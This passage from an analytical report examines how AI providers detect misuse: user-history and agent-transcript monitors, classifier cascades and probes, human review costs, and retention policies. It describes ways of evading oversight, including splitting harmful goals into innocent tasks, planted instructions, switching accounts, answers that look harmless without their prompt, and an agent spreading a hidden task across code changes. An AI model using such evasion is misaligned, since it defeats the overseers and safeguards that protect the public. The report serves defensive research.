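Real requests are harder to classify. Brown and colleagues simulated users with 10 to 400 past prompts. For each user, their system selected up to 30 prompts that the trained classifier rated most suspicious and gave them together to a language model, which judged whether the user was harmful. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the small trained classifier as the judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on using a model that can relate the prompts to one another.

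In the simple model, the rise from 0.71 to 0.86 roughly doubles $d$. Four independent requests would be enough to do that, but the simulated users had at least ten. One likely reason the gain wasn't larger is that the classifier's errors aren't independent. A toxicologist may send hundreds of questions that all look slightly suspicious for the same innocent reason, and averaging their scores won't remove that error.

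Subtle misuse also resembles ordinary use because harmful users send innocent prompts too, some of which may be a deliberate disguise and some their ordinary work. These prompts make harmful ones a smaller share of everything the classifier scores, so precision falls. The user-level system handled this much better than single-prompt classification did, because it kept the most suspicious prompts. Even so, when Brown and colleagues set it to catch 90% of the misuse, in every mixture they tested fewer than one in five of its flags were correct.

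Examining an account's history doesn't remove the problem of rare events either. Suppose the example service's billion exchanges come from 100 million accounts, and its 1,000 cases of misuse come from 50 of them. A monitor that caught 90% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would find 45 harmful accounts and raise about 100,000 false alarms. About one flagged account in 2,200 would be harmful. Using histories does improve recall, because the monitor can find subtle misuse that would look harmless one exchange at a time.

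### Watching what an agent does

Pramod and colleagues obtained much better scores on a benchmark they developed at the University of Oxford. In some of its roughly 6,200 transcripts, a user divides a harmful goal into innocent-looking tasks for an AI agent. In others, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The best of the 17 monitor configurations reached an AUC of about 0.95 on the divided tasks and 0.99 on the planted instructions.

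These results probably differ from Brown and colleagues' partly because an agent's transcript includes some of what happens after the model helps. A provider can't see what a person does with information from a chatbot, but when an agent collects passwords and emails them to a stranger, a monitor can read both actions in the transcript.

The clearest evidence for this came from transcripts with planted instructions. The benign and harmful transcripts contained the same instructions and differed only in whether the agent followed them. When a monitor based on Google's Gemma 4 model rated how malicious the whole conversation was, its AUC was only 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Its AUC rose to 0.985 when it instead rated the agent's latest action, using the rest of the conversation as context.

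Monitors also did better when they could see earlier parts of the transcript. With false positives limited to 10%, a monitor that saw only one of the agent's messages at a time caught 78% of the harmful transcripts on the divided tasks, while one that also saw everything before the message caught 94%. Mixing unrelated, benign requests into some of the harmful transcripts reduced the share caught by at most five percentage points. This effect was much smaller than the one Brown and colleagues found, perhaps because these monitors could still see the agent's harmful actions.

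But more history isn't always enough. Pramod and colleagues cite research by Hills and colleagues (2026) on an AI agent that spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more of the agent's past work failed to catch the task, but a monitor that also tracked how suspicion was building up caught it.

The timing of the alarms was much worse. On divided tasks, the monitors that judged actions raised their first alarm between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 33% to 50% of harmful transcripts. Nearly all of the mistimed alarms came too early. For a provider that wants to prevent harm, an early alarm is better than a late one, since the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible. But many of the early alarms came at preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. Innocent users take similar steps, so a monitor that stops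 people at that point will stop some of them too.

Monitors also flagged agents that refused to do harm. Pramod and colleagues wrote alternative endings for harmful transcripts, in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step. With most of the models they tested, the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider might disagree, since the user had still asked for help with something harmful and might try again after the refusal.

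These results are hard to apply to a public service mainly because they allow a false-positive rate of 10%. At the example service, a monitor that wrongly flagged 10% of exchanges would produce 100 million false alarms a day, 200 times as many as the example classifier. Even Fable 5's deliberately cautious safeguards triggered, rightly or wrongly, in less than 5% of sessions at launch.

At a stricter false-positive limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type that Pramod and colleagues tested with Gemma had no usable threshold. More than 2% of benign transcripts had received the highest possible score, so even the strictest threshold flagged too many. A finer scoring scale might fix this, but only if the model can tell those benign transcripts from the harmful ones. Assuming normally distributed scores, a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 would catch about 22% of misuse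 at a 0.1% false-positive rate. This assumption was too pessimistic at 10%, where it predicts a recall of 85% and the monitor achieved 94%, but that result doesn't show how accurate the assumption would be at a limit 100 times stricter.

The transcripts are also artificial, because Gemma generated all the agents' messages in the divided tasks and simulated the results of their tools. Pramod and colleagues caution that a good score suggests a monitor will catch unintentional breaches of the rules, but doesn't show how well it would catch someone trying to avoid it.

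### Storing histories and linking accounts

Stateful monitoring requires a provider to store data it could otherwise discard, and it may also require processing the same text many times. If a monitor rereads the whole conversation after every message, the amount it reads grows with the square of the conversation's length. In a conversation of 72 messages of equal length, it reads the equivalent of 2,628 messages instead of 72. Brown and colleagues' system avoids most of this by keeping only the most suspicious prompts and making one extra call to a model, but it can miss a pattern of prompts that each look entirely harmless.

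The provider also has to know which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues assume that it can trace all of a person's requests to one stable identity, such as an account. An attacker who can afford replacement accounts can split their requests among them. Conversely, if a business sends thousands of users' requests through one account without identifying each user, unrelated questions from different people may together look like a plan.

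Brown and colleagues suggest that providers consider stronger identity or payment checks, which would make accounts harder to discard. They also note that a person who switches accounts may leave signs of doing so. But identity checks apply to everyone and attach a real name to a stored record of what that person has asked. For an innocent user with a medical or legal problem, this can be worse than an occasional false alarm.

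### Anthropic's 30-day retention rule

Some attacks become visible only across many requests, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples. For this reason, Anthropic introduced a rule on 9 June 2026 that it would keep prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days. The rule reduced privacy for organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, whose prompts and outputs Anthropic had not kept before. It already kept this material for its consumer plans. Anthropic also expected the stored data to help it identify and reduce false positives.

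Anthropic says its employees can open a conversation only if the system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers does this work with tools that prevent copying, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. The deadline protects customers but limits how far back a monitor can look for a pattern.

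Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for corporate customers, pointed out that the rule overrode the zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. A company could keep its old terms only by not using the new models. Forrester also suggested that safety monitoring and government access to data were converging, because the 30-day period matched one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release. But that order concerns the models, and sharing a model doesn't require a company to hand over its customers' prompts.

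Anthropic later offered a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It still maintains that it can't detect the most sophisticated misuse by analysing each interaction separately and immediately discarding it. But it acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. Some have rules about who may see legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety.

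The new system lets these customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated monitors analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or the use of stolen login details. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and transfer. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported in November that the system had entered public beta.

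OpenAI has been working on the same problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), in August it was testing with early customers a system that would look for misuse across related interactions without OpenAI retaining the customer's data. The system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

These arrangements reduce how much a provider learns about innocent customers, but stateful monitoring still takes resources. Under Anthropic's scheme, somebody has to store the history, and the customer has to separate real misuse from false alarms. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes this separation as an internal task for the customer. This should work well when the customer is the victim, for instance when a thief is using its login details, because its staff know which employees should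 have access and what they normally do. That gives them some of the context missing from the text. The safeguard is weaker when the people misusing the model are the ones who receive the flags.

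## What it costs to screen every exchange by machine

A provider that screens its traffic pays for every exchange, harmful or not. If one check costs $c$ and the service handles $N$ exchanges a day, the daily bill is $cN$, however little misuse there is. Prevalence $\pi$ and recall $r$ matter only when the provider divides the bill by the number of cases caught:

$$\text{cost per catch}=\frac{cN}{r\pi N}=\frac{c}{r\pi}$$

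The example service runs about 1.1 million checks for each case of misuse it catches. If misuse were ten times rarer, the total bill would stay the same, so each case caught would cost ten times as much.

A single check can be very cheap. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, timed ten content classifiers. One with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) took 10.3 milliseconds per prompt on a chip priced at 1.50 dollars an hour. At that speed, a billion checks a day would take about 2,900 chip-hours and cost about 4,300 dollars. If the classifier caught the same share of misuse as in the example, each catch would cost about five dollars.

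That price depends on checking prompts in batches of 512. Checking them one at a time, on a faster chip, cost about 30 times as much. But a batch of 512 takes about five seconds, a long time to delay an answer, so large batches are better for reviewing exchanges afterwards than for blocking them. In May 2025, Anthropic was already using more powerful offline classifiers alongside its real-time ones.

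More capable classifiers cost far more to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of the service. *PGuard* (2026) found that running a separate large classifier alongside a model raised the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the unguarded model.

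### The cascade formula

Providers avoid most of this expense with a cascade. Suppose the cheap check costs $c_1$, the expensive check costs $c_2$, and the cheap check escalates a share $e$ of exchanges. Every exchange incurs $c_1$, and a share $e$ of them also incurs $c_2$, so the average cost per exchange is

$$C=c_1+e\,c_2$$

In one cascade that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, the cheap check cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the expensive check costs 1 unit, the average is

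$$C=0.333+0.10\times 1=0.433$$

The cascade therefore costs 43% as much as running the expensive check on everything. The cheap check makes up 77% of that cost (0.333 of 0.433), so halving its price would save 38%, while ending escalation altogether would save only 23%.

The cost still grows with total traffic, because nearly everything the cheap check escalates is innocent. At the example service, 10% of traffic is 100 million exchanges a day, of which at most 1,000 are misuse. The provider can tolerate this many false alarms at this stage because it only checks the exchanges again and doesn't refuse the users.

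### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published costs for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. The figures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype screening system that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing. An updated version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The rise in refusals wasn't statistically significant.

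This design used one classifier for the prompt and a smaller one for the answer. Testers got past it by getting answers that looked harmless unless read with the prompt. Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together while the model is still writing. Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the classifiers' computing cost rose by 50% because a larger model had to read the answers.

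The two-stage version used in the calculation above cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from a more efficient version of the expensive classifier, which accounted for a factor of three and leaves about 1.8 for the cascade. The formula gives 2.3, so the published figures, some of which are approximate, are not quite consistent.

### How a linear probe works

Since the cheap check made up 77% of the cost, Anthropic's next step was to replace it with something much cheaper. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of activations, which it normally discards after use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

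$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, and the function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on harmful and harmless examples.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated $x$. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

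One token can produce a misleadingly high score, so Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and uses a running average in deployment. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but many harmful exchanges begin innocently. To keep the probe from learning to flag those innocent openings, Anthropic gives more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful.

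In the resulting system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score combines the two. With $c_1$ close to zero, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier 0.433. Anthropic reports the same eightfold reduction in computation, and a 40-fold reduction compared with the exchange classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month of tests, which is the rate used for the example service. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation Claude Opus 4 requires.

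The probe and the separate classifier also each caught some attacks that the other missed. But the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so some of the people most likely to ask dual-use questions were also more likely to have their requests checked a second time.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of probes used to monitor AI agents, warns that even an AUC of 0.998 doesn't prove that a probe identifies malicious content, because it may have learned a shortcut that happens to separate the test cases. A probe can also become outdated when the provider updates the model whose activations it reads.

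### Probes at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as classifying the same prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models. The researchers also tested a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

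The probe and Flash had similar overall scores, but they made different mistakes.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged short prompts unrelated to security | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged short, benign security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flagged longer, benign security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks that developed over a conversation | 26% | 14% |

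Neither would be accurate enough to block exchanges at the example service. A false-positive rate of 0.7% would produce seven million false alarms a day, and even 0.3% would produce three million. Flash missed about half as many gradual attacks as the other, but flagged more benign conversations about security.

Long prompts were also hard to screen. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. Probes that scored a text by its highest-scoring tokens missed almost none, but one of them flagged 82% of the benign long prompts, since a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. The selected probe, which averages over short stretches and takes the highest result, missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts.

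OpenAI also monitors activations. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models that the company treats as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, two of them have activation classifiers that pause a suspicious answer until a separate check decides whether it may continue, so only users whose answers are flagged have to wait.

### What the cheap check misses

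Misuse that the cheap check doesn't escalate never reaches the expensive one. If the cheap check escalates a share $r_1$ of misuse, and the expensive check flags a share $r_2$ of what it receives, the recall of the whole cascade is

$$r=r_1\times r_2$$

If the first check flags 95% of misuse and the expensive check confirms 95% of that, the cascade catches only about 90% of misuse. Even a perfect expensive check can't raise the cascade's recall above that of the first check, $r_1$. *PGuard* describes this ceiling as "intrinsic to any cascade".

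This ceiling can be very low for subtle misuse. Suppose the cheap check has an AUC of 0.76, as Brown and colleagues' trained classifier did on divided tasks, and its scores are normally distributed. If it escalated 5.5% of benign traffic, it would escalate only about 27% of the misuse. To escalate 90% of the misuse, it would have to escalate 61% of benign traffic, and the expensive checks would cost 11 times as much. Brown and colleagues' test consisted of hard cases, so a provider with more ordinary traffic could probably escalate less. But if the whole cascade is cheap, the expensive check may receive little of the subtle misuse.

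The result also depends on what the cheap check is designed to detect. OpenAI's detects only the topic, so it should send both a toxicologist's question and a poisoner's to the expensive check. It misses little subtle misuse within its topics, but it escalates nearly everyone who works on them. Anthropic's flags exchanges that seem harmful, which leaves the expensive check less to process but means the stage with the least computing power has to judge harm.

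Adding a safeguard has the opposite effect when each one can block an exchange on its own. The system catches more misuse but also raises more false alarms. A model's own training to refuse is one such safeguard. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes testing versions of an OpenAI model on requests about evading screening. An early version with its separate biology classifiers switched off rarely refused, while every version with full production safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

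### Screening for broader kinds of misuse

Cheap classifiers suit weapons topics because little ordinary traffic comes close to those topics. Anthropic worked with the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency on a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the classifier caught 94.8% of such questions in tests and raised no false alarms. Even this narrow classifier needed specialist help from the agency, which drew up the list of warning signs during a year of testing.

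Fraud and espionage can involve almost any subject. To detect misuse in general, Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations, a method described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, Claude follows a short instruction to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model still has its processed version of the conversation in memory, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few more tokens.

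On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. But its false-positive rate is 20 times the example classifier's and would produce ten million false alarms a day at the example service. The 78% also isn't strictly recall, because it leaves out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

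Evidence on how large a classifier needs to be is mixed. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a small model that is competitive with classifiers 23 to 90 times its size, including at sorting content into 14 categories of harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is a general ability, and reports that specialised commercial products performed poorly. On *GMP* (2026), a benchmark in which content can break several rules at once and the rules can change, the most capable models tended to score highest, but they could be too expensive and slow for live use. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model, ranked in the middle to upper part of the field on one of the two tasks with an average F1 score of only 0.58. Small models may be good enough for familiar harms but may fall behind when the answer depends on context or unfamiliar rules.

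A provider could instead run many narrow probes together. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that the computing each probe needs then starts to matter, and proposes more compact probes. False alarms also add up, however little computing the probes need. Twenty probes that each flagged 0.05% of benign exchanges could together flag up to 1%.

### Computing costs have fallen faster than errors

The two costs have changed differently across Anthropic's four systems. The refusal rates below come from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and the last column gives the number of refusals each rate would produce in a billion exchanges.

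| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Refusals per billion exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 730,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360,000 |
| Probe with separate classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500,000 |

The computing needed for screening fell by a factor of 29 from the oldest system to the newest, while the refusal rate fell by less than a third. The system that needed the least computing had a higher refusal rate than the two before it, although the rates come from different models and periods.

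Refusal rates also depend on the thresholds Anthropic chose, so the company could have used better classifiers to refuse fewer people. It seems to have used much of the improvement to strengthen protection instead. Testers found 0.019 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in the oldest system and 0.005 in the newest, a nearly fourfold drop. The amount of computing required fell by much more.

Anthropic prefers a more favourable comparison, between the 0.05% and the 0.38-point rise reported in 2025, which gives an 87% drop in refusals, or nearly eightfold. Over the same period, the added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%, roughly 24-fold, though the percentages refer to different Claude models. The gap between savings and accuracy gains is wider for Google's probe, which is more than 10,000 times cheaper than Flash but makes about as many errors overall.

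Engineers can cut computing costs by reusing activations, checking prompts in batches or training smaller classifiers, but none of these methods adds facts that are missing from the text. A provider can spend the savings on larger models or on checking longer histories, but it still has to deal with the false alarms.

Those false alarms can make a product worse. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with unrelated tasks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives.

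At the example service, screening with the eight-billion-parameter classifier would cost about 4,300 dollars a day, or less than a cent of computing for each of 500,000 false alarms. A reviewer paid 20 dollars an hour earns a cent in under two seconds.

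## What human review costs

Spending five minutes reviewing an alarm costs about 1.67 dollars at a wage of 20 dollars an hour, nearly 200 times as much as the computing behind that alarm. The example service raises about 500,000 alarms a day, so reviewing them all would take roughly 42,000 hours, or 5,200 eight-hour shifts, every day. Wages alone would be about 835,000 dollars a day. Because misuse continues at weekends, the provider would need about 7,300 reviewers working five days a week, and more to cover holidays and illness.

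The five minutes are an assumption. A reviewer may need less than a minute to clear a question about a school biology exam, and an hour to follow an AI agent through a long task. If each alarm takes time $t$, and reviewers recognise a share $h$ of the true cases they read, then

$$\text{time per case found}=\frac{t}{\text{precision}\times h}$$

Even perfect reviewers at the example service would spend about 46 hours, more than a working week, for each case they found. A tenfold improvement in precision would cut that to under five hours. Reading ten times as fast would save the same amount of time, but hurried reviewers would probably make more mistakes.

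Judging whole accounts can produce fewer alarms, but it gives reviewers more to read. The hypothetical account monitor in the section on subtle misuse wrongly flagged about 100,000 accounts. If a reviewer needed half an hour to read each account's history, the work would take about 50,000 hours, which is more than reviewing single exchanges would take.

### How staffing limits the flag rate

A provider with a fixed number of reviewers can work backwards from their time to the highest flag rate it can tolerate. If $S$ reviewers each work $H$ hours a day on a service with $N$ daily exchanges, they can read every alarm only if

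$$\text{flag rate}\le\frac{SH}{tN}$$

At the example service, 100 reviewers could read 9,600 alarms a day, so the classifier could flag at most about one exchange in 104,000. That limit is 1/52 of the present flag rate and close to the false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson wanted for intrusion detection. If traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the provider has to halve the flag rate.

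The table shows how this would affect recall, assuming normally distributed scores. The starting point is the example classifier's 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

| Reviewers on shift | Alarms they can read a day | Highest flag rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 960 | 0.0001% | 38% |
| 100 | 9,600 | 0.001% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 96,000 | 0.01% | 80% |
| 5,200 | 500,000 | 0.05% | 90% |

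The figures for small teams are probably optimistic, because they depend on the few benign exchanges with the most extreme scores, and real scores may not follow a bell curve that far out. Even so, a short-staffed provider should raise the threshold instead of reading alarms at random. With a higher threshold, 100 reviewers would see about 610 cases of misuse a day, compared with about 17 if they read a random 9,600 of the original alarms. However, they would miss the cases with the lowest scores, which are likely to include much of the subtle misuse.

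The Trust & Safety Professional Association, an organisation for people who moderate online content, says a score threshold can be based on how much reviewers can handle. It also describes using two thresholds, for example by automatically removing content that scores above 0.99 and sending anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a person. Reviewers are then left with the more ambiguous cases, which probably take longest.

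### Why people miss rare targets

A reviewer at the example service who reads 96 alarms a shift would see a real case about once every six shifts. The evidence on how people perform when targets are this rare comes from other fields, mostly experiments in which people search images.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of possible remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

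In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this also happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. Cancer prevalence there was about 0.3%, and the added cases raised it to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer.

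The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference could have been due to chance. The settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful in the clinic.

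About 0.18% of the example service's alarms are real misuse, which is somewhat lower than the rate of cancer among those patients. If the service's reviewers also missed 30% of the real cases they read, they would find 630 of the 900, and the whole system's recall would fall from 90% to 63%.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets using data from Airport Scanner, a game in which players search luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data covered about 200 million searches. Mitroff concluded that players gave less priority to the kinds of target that almost never appeared. Similarly, reviewers who see fraud every week may overlook a kind of misuse they have never seen.

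Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People could still tell targets from other items about as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may indicate publication bias. In effect, reviewers add their own stricter threshold to the one the provider has set.

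Searchers who learned after every decision whether they had been right became even more reluctant to report a target, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories can shift the other way and include milder examples as clear ones become rarer. Judging whether a request is misuse may be closer to sorting than to searching a picture, and reviewers seldom learn what the user did next. Reviewers of AI traffic might therefore miss rare cases, as the radiologists did, or gradually start to see misuse in innocent requests. At the example service, wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms would add 5,000 innocent exchanges a day to at most 900 real cases.

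These habits are hard to correct. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports more success from planting known targets throughout the task and following them with feedback. But the benefit was greater the more often the planted targets were the same kind people later had to find, so it may not carry over to other kinds. In breast screening, planting cases worked no better than having two people read every image.

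The example service could raise the share of misuse among its alarms from 0.18% to 2% by planting about 9,300 cases a day. This would add less than 2% to the reviewers' workload, whereas having a second person read every alarm would double it. Planted cases would also let the service measure how much misuse of the planted kinds reviewers miss.

### False alarms in security operations centres

Analysts in security operations centres, who check alarms from software that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions, do work that is closer to a misuse reviewer's. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in the UK. This evidence also comes from another field, and from a small group whom the researchers reached through their own contacts.

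Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed. Eighteen thought a person had to take part in the first analysis of a possible incident. Some large organisations received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. If those analysts had tried to read every alert in an eight-hour shift, they would have had less than six seconds for each. In practice, other software first combines alerts into fewer alarms.

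The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false. "We still have to look at them," the analyst added. One survey respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200. Even the lower rate, 1%, is more than five times the example classifier's precision.

In most of the alarms that analysts called false, the software had correctly recognised a pattern that had a legitimate explanation. Participants distinguished these "benign triggers" from false alarms with no real security event behind them. One rule, for example, correctly identified outdated versions of Java, but many companies knowingly kept using them. Another rule searched for "drop table", a command that can delete part of a database, and went off whenever one customer sold a piece of furniture of the same name. The analysts couldn't switch it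 off because it was also there to catch real attacks.

An authorised security test on an AI service is also a benign trigger. Security analysts resolved such cases using facts that weren't in the alarm, such as a customer's working hours or its recent purchase of another company. An AI provider's reviewers often know much less about the person behind an account.

Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking so many alarms can exhaust analysts and make them stop trusting the tools. Their example is the 2013 theft of credit card data from Target, an American retailer. Target's new software detected the malware, and its security centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. Target's staff had also disabled a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. By contrast, analysts who worked for outside customers tended to report anything suspicious, for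 fear of fines or of appearing incompetent.

Researchers haven't settled how much harm false alarms do in these centres. A 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't consider them a major problem. But when Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people, 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produced an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed.

### Anthropic's audit of 133 million exchanges

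A provider can avoid most of this work if a model reads everything and passes only the most worrying material to people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an audit of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off logging, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts.

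Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every human turn for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but judged a few conversations potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

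People would need about 11 million hours to read 133 million exchanges at five minutes each. Even at an hour each, the 92 transcripts would take one person fewer than 12 eight-hour shifts. Machine triage made it possible to search material that no staff could have read.

But Sonnet 5 did only part of the sorting. Anthropic could identify the people behind nearly 95% of the model's flags as its own staff or testers, which a provider can't usually do with the public. Knowing that someone is a tester also doesn't rule out misuse. The *Risk Report* acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contracting firms, for instance as a red-teamer. A dangerous request from that person would have looked like part of the job. The random sample gives only limited reassurance, because even though none of the 30 red-teaming transcripts sampled was concerning,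 up to 34 of the full 378 could be, at 95% confidence.

The audit can't show how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed, because staff read only the transcripts it flagged. If Sonnet 5 catches 90% of real misuse and there were just two cases, it had a 99% chance of flagging at least one. If it catches only 10%, as might be true of subtle misuse, there could have been 28 cases and still a 5% chance that it flagged none of them. The clean result is therefore strong evidence that misuse was rare if the rate is 90%, but weak evidence if it is 10%. Screening only the human turns may also have lowered the rate, since a model's answer sometimes reveals the purpose of an innocent-looking request.

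Checking 30,000 unflagged exchanges by hand would have taken staff 2,500 hours. Even if they had found nothing, there could still have been up to about 13,000 cases among the 133 million, by the rule of three. The red-teaming conversations offer a quicker check. If Anthropic counted the ones that asked for help with biological weapons, the share of those that Sonnet 5 flagged would estimate its recall, at least for overt requests.

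Anthropic concluded from this gap that others were more likely to exist. It learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip, after a few contractors had obtained an access key and used models, including the highly capable Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work.

### Account bans and appeals

Appeals also help find errors, but they rely on users to report them. Anthropic (2026) publishes the number of accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. The table compares the figures for the first half of 2026 with those for the previous six months.

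| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
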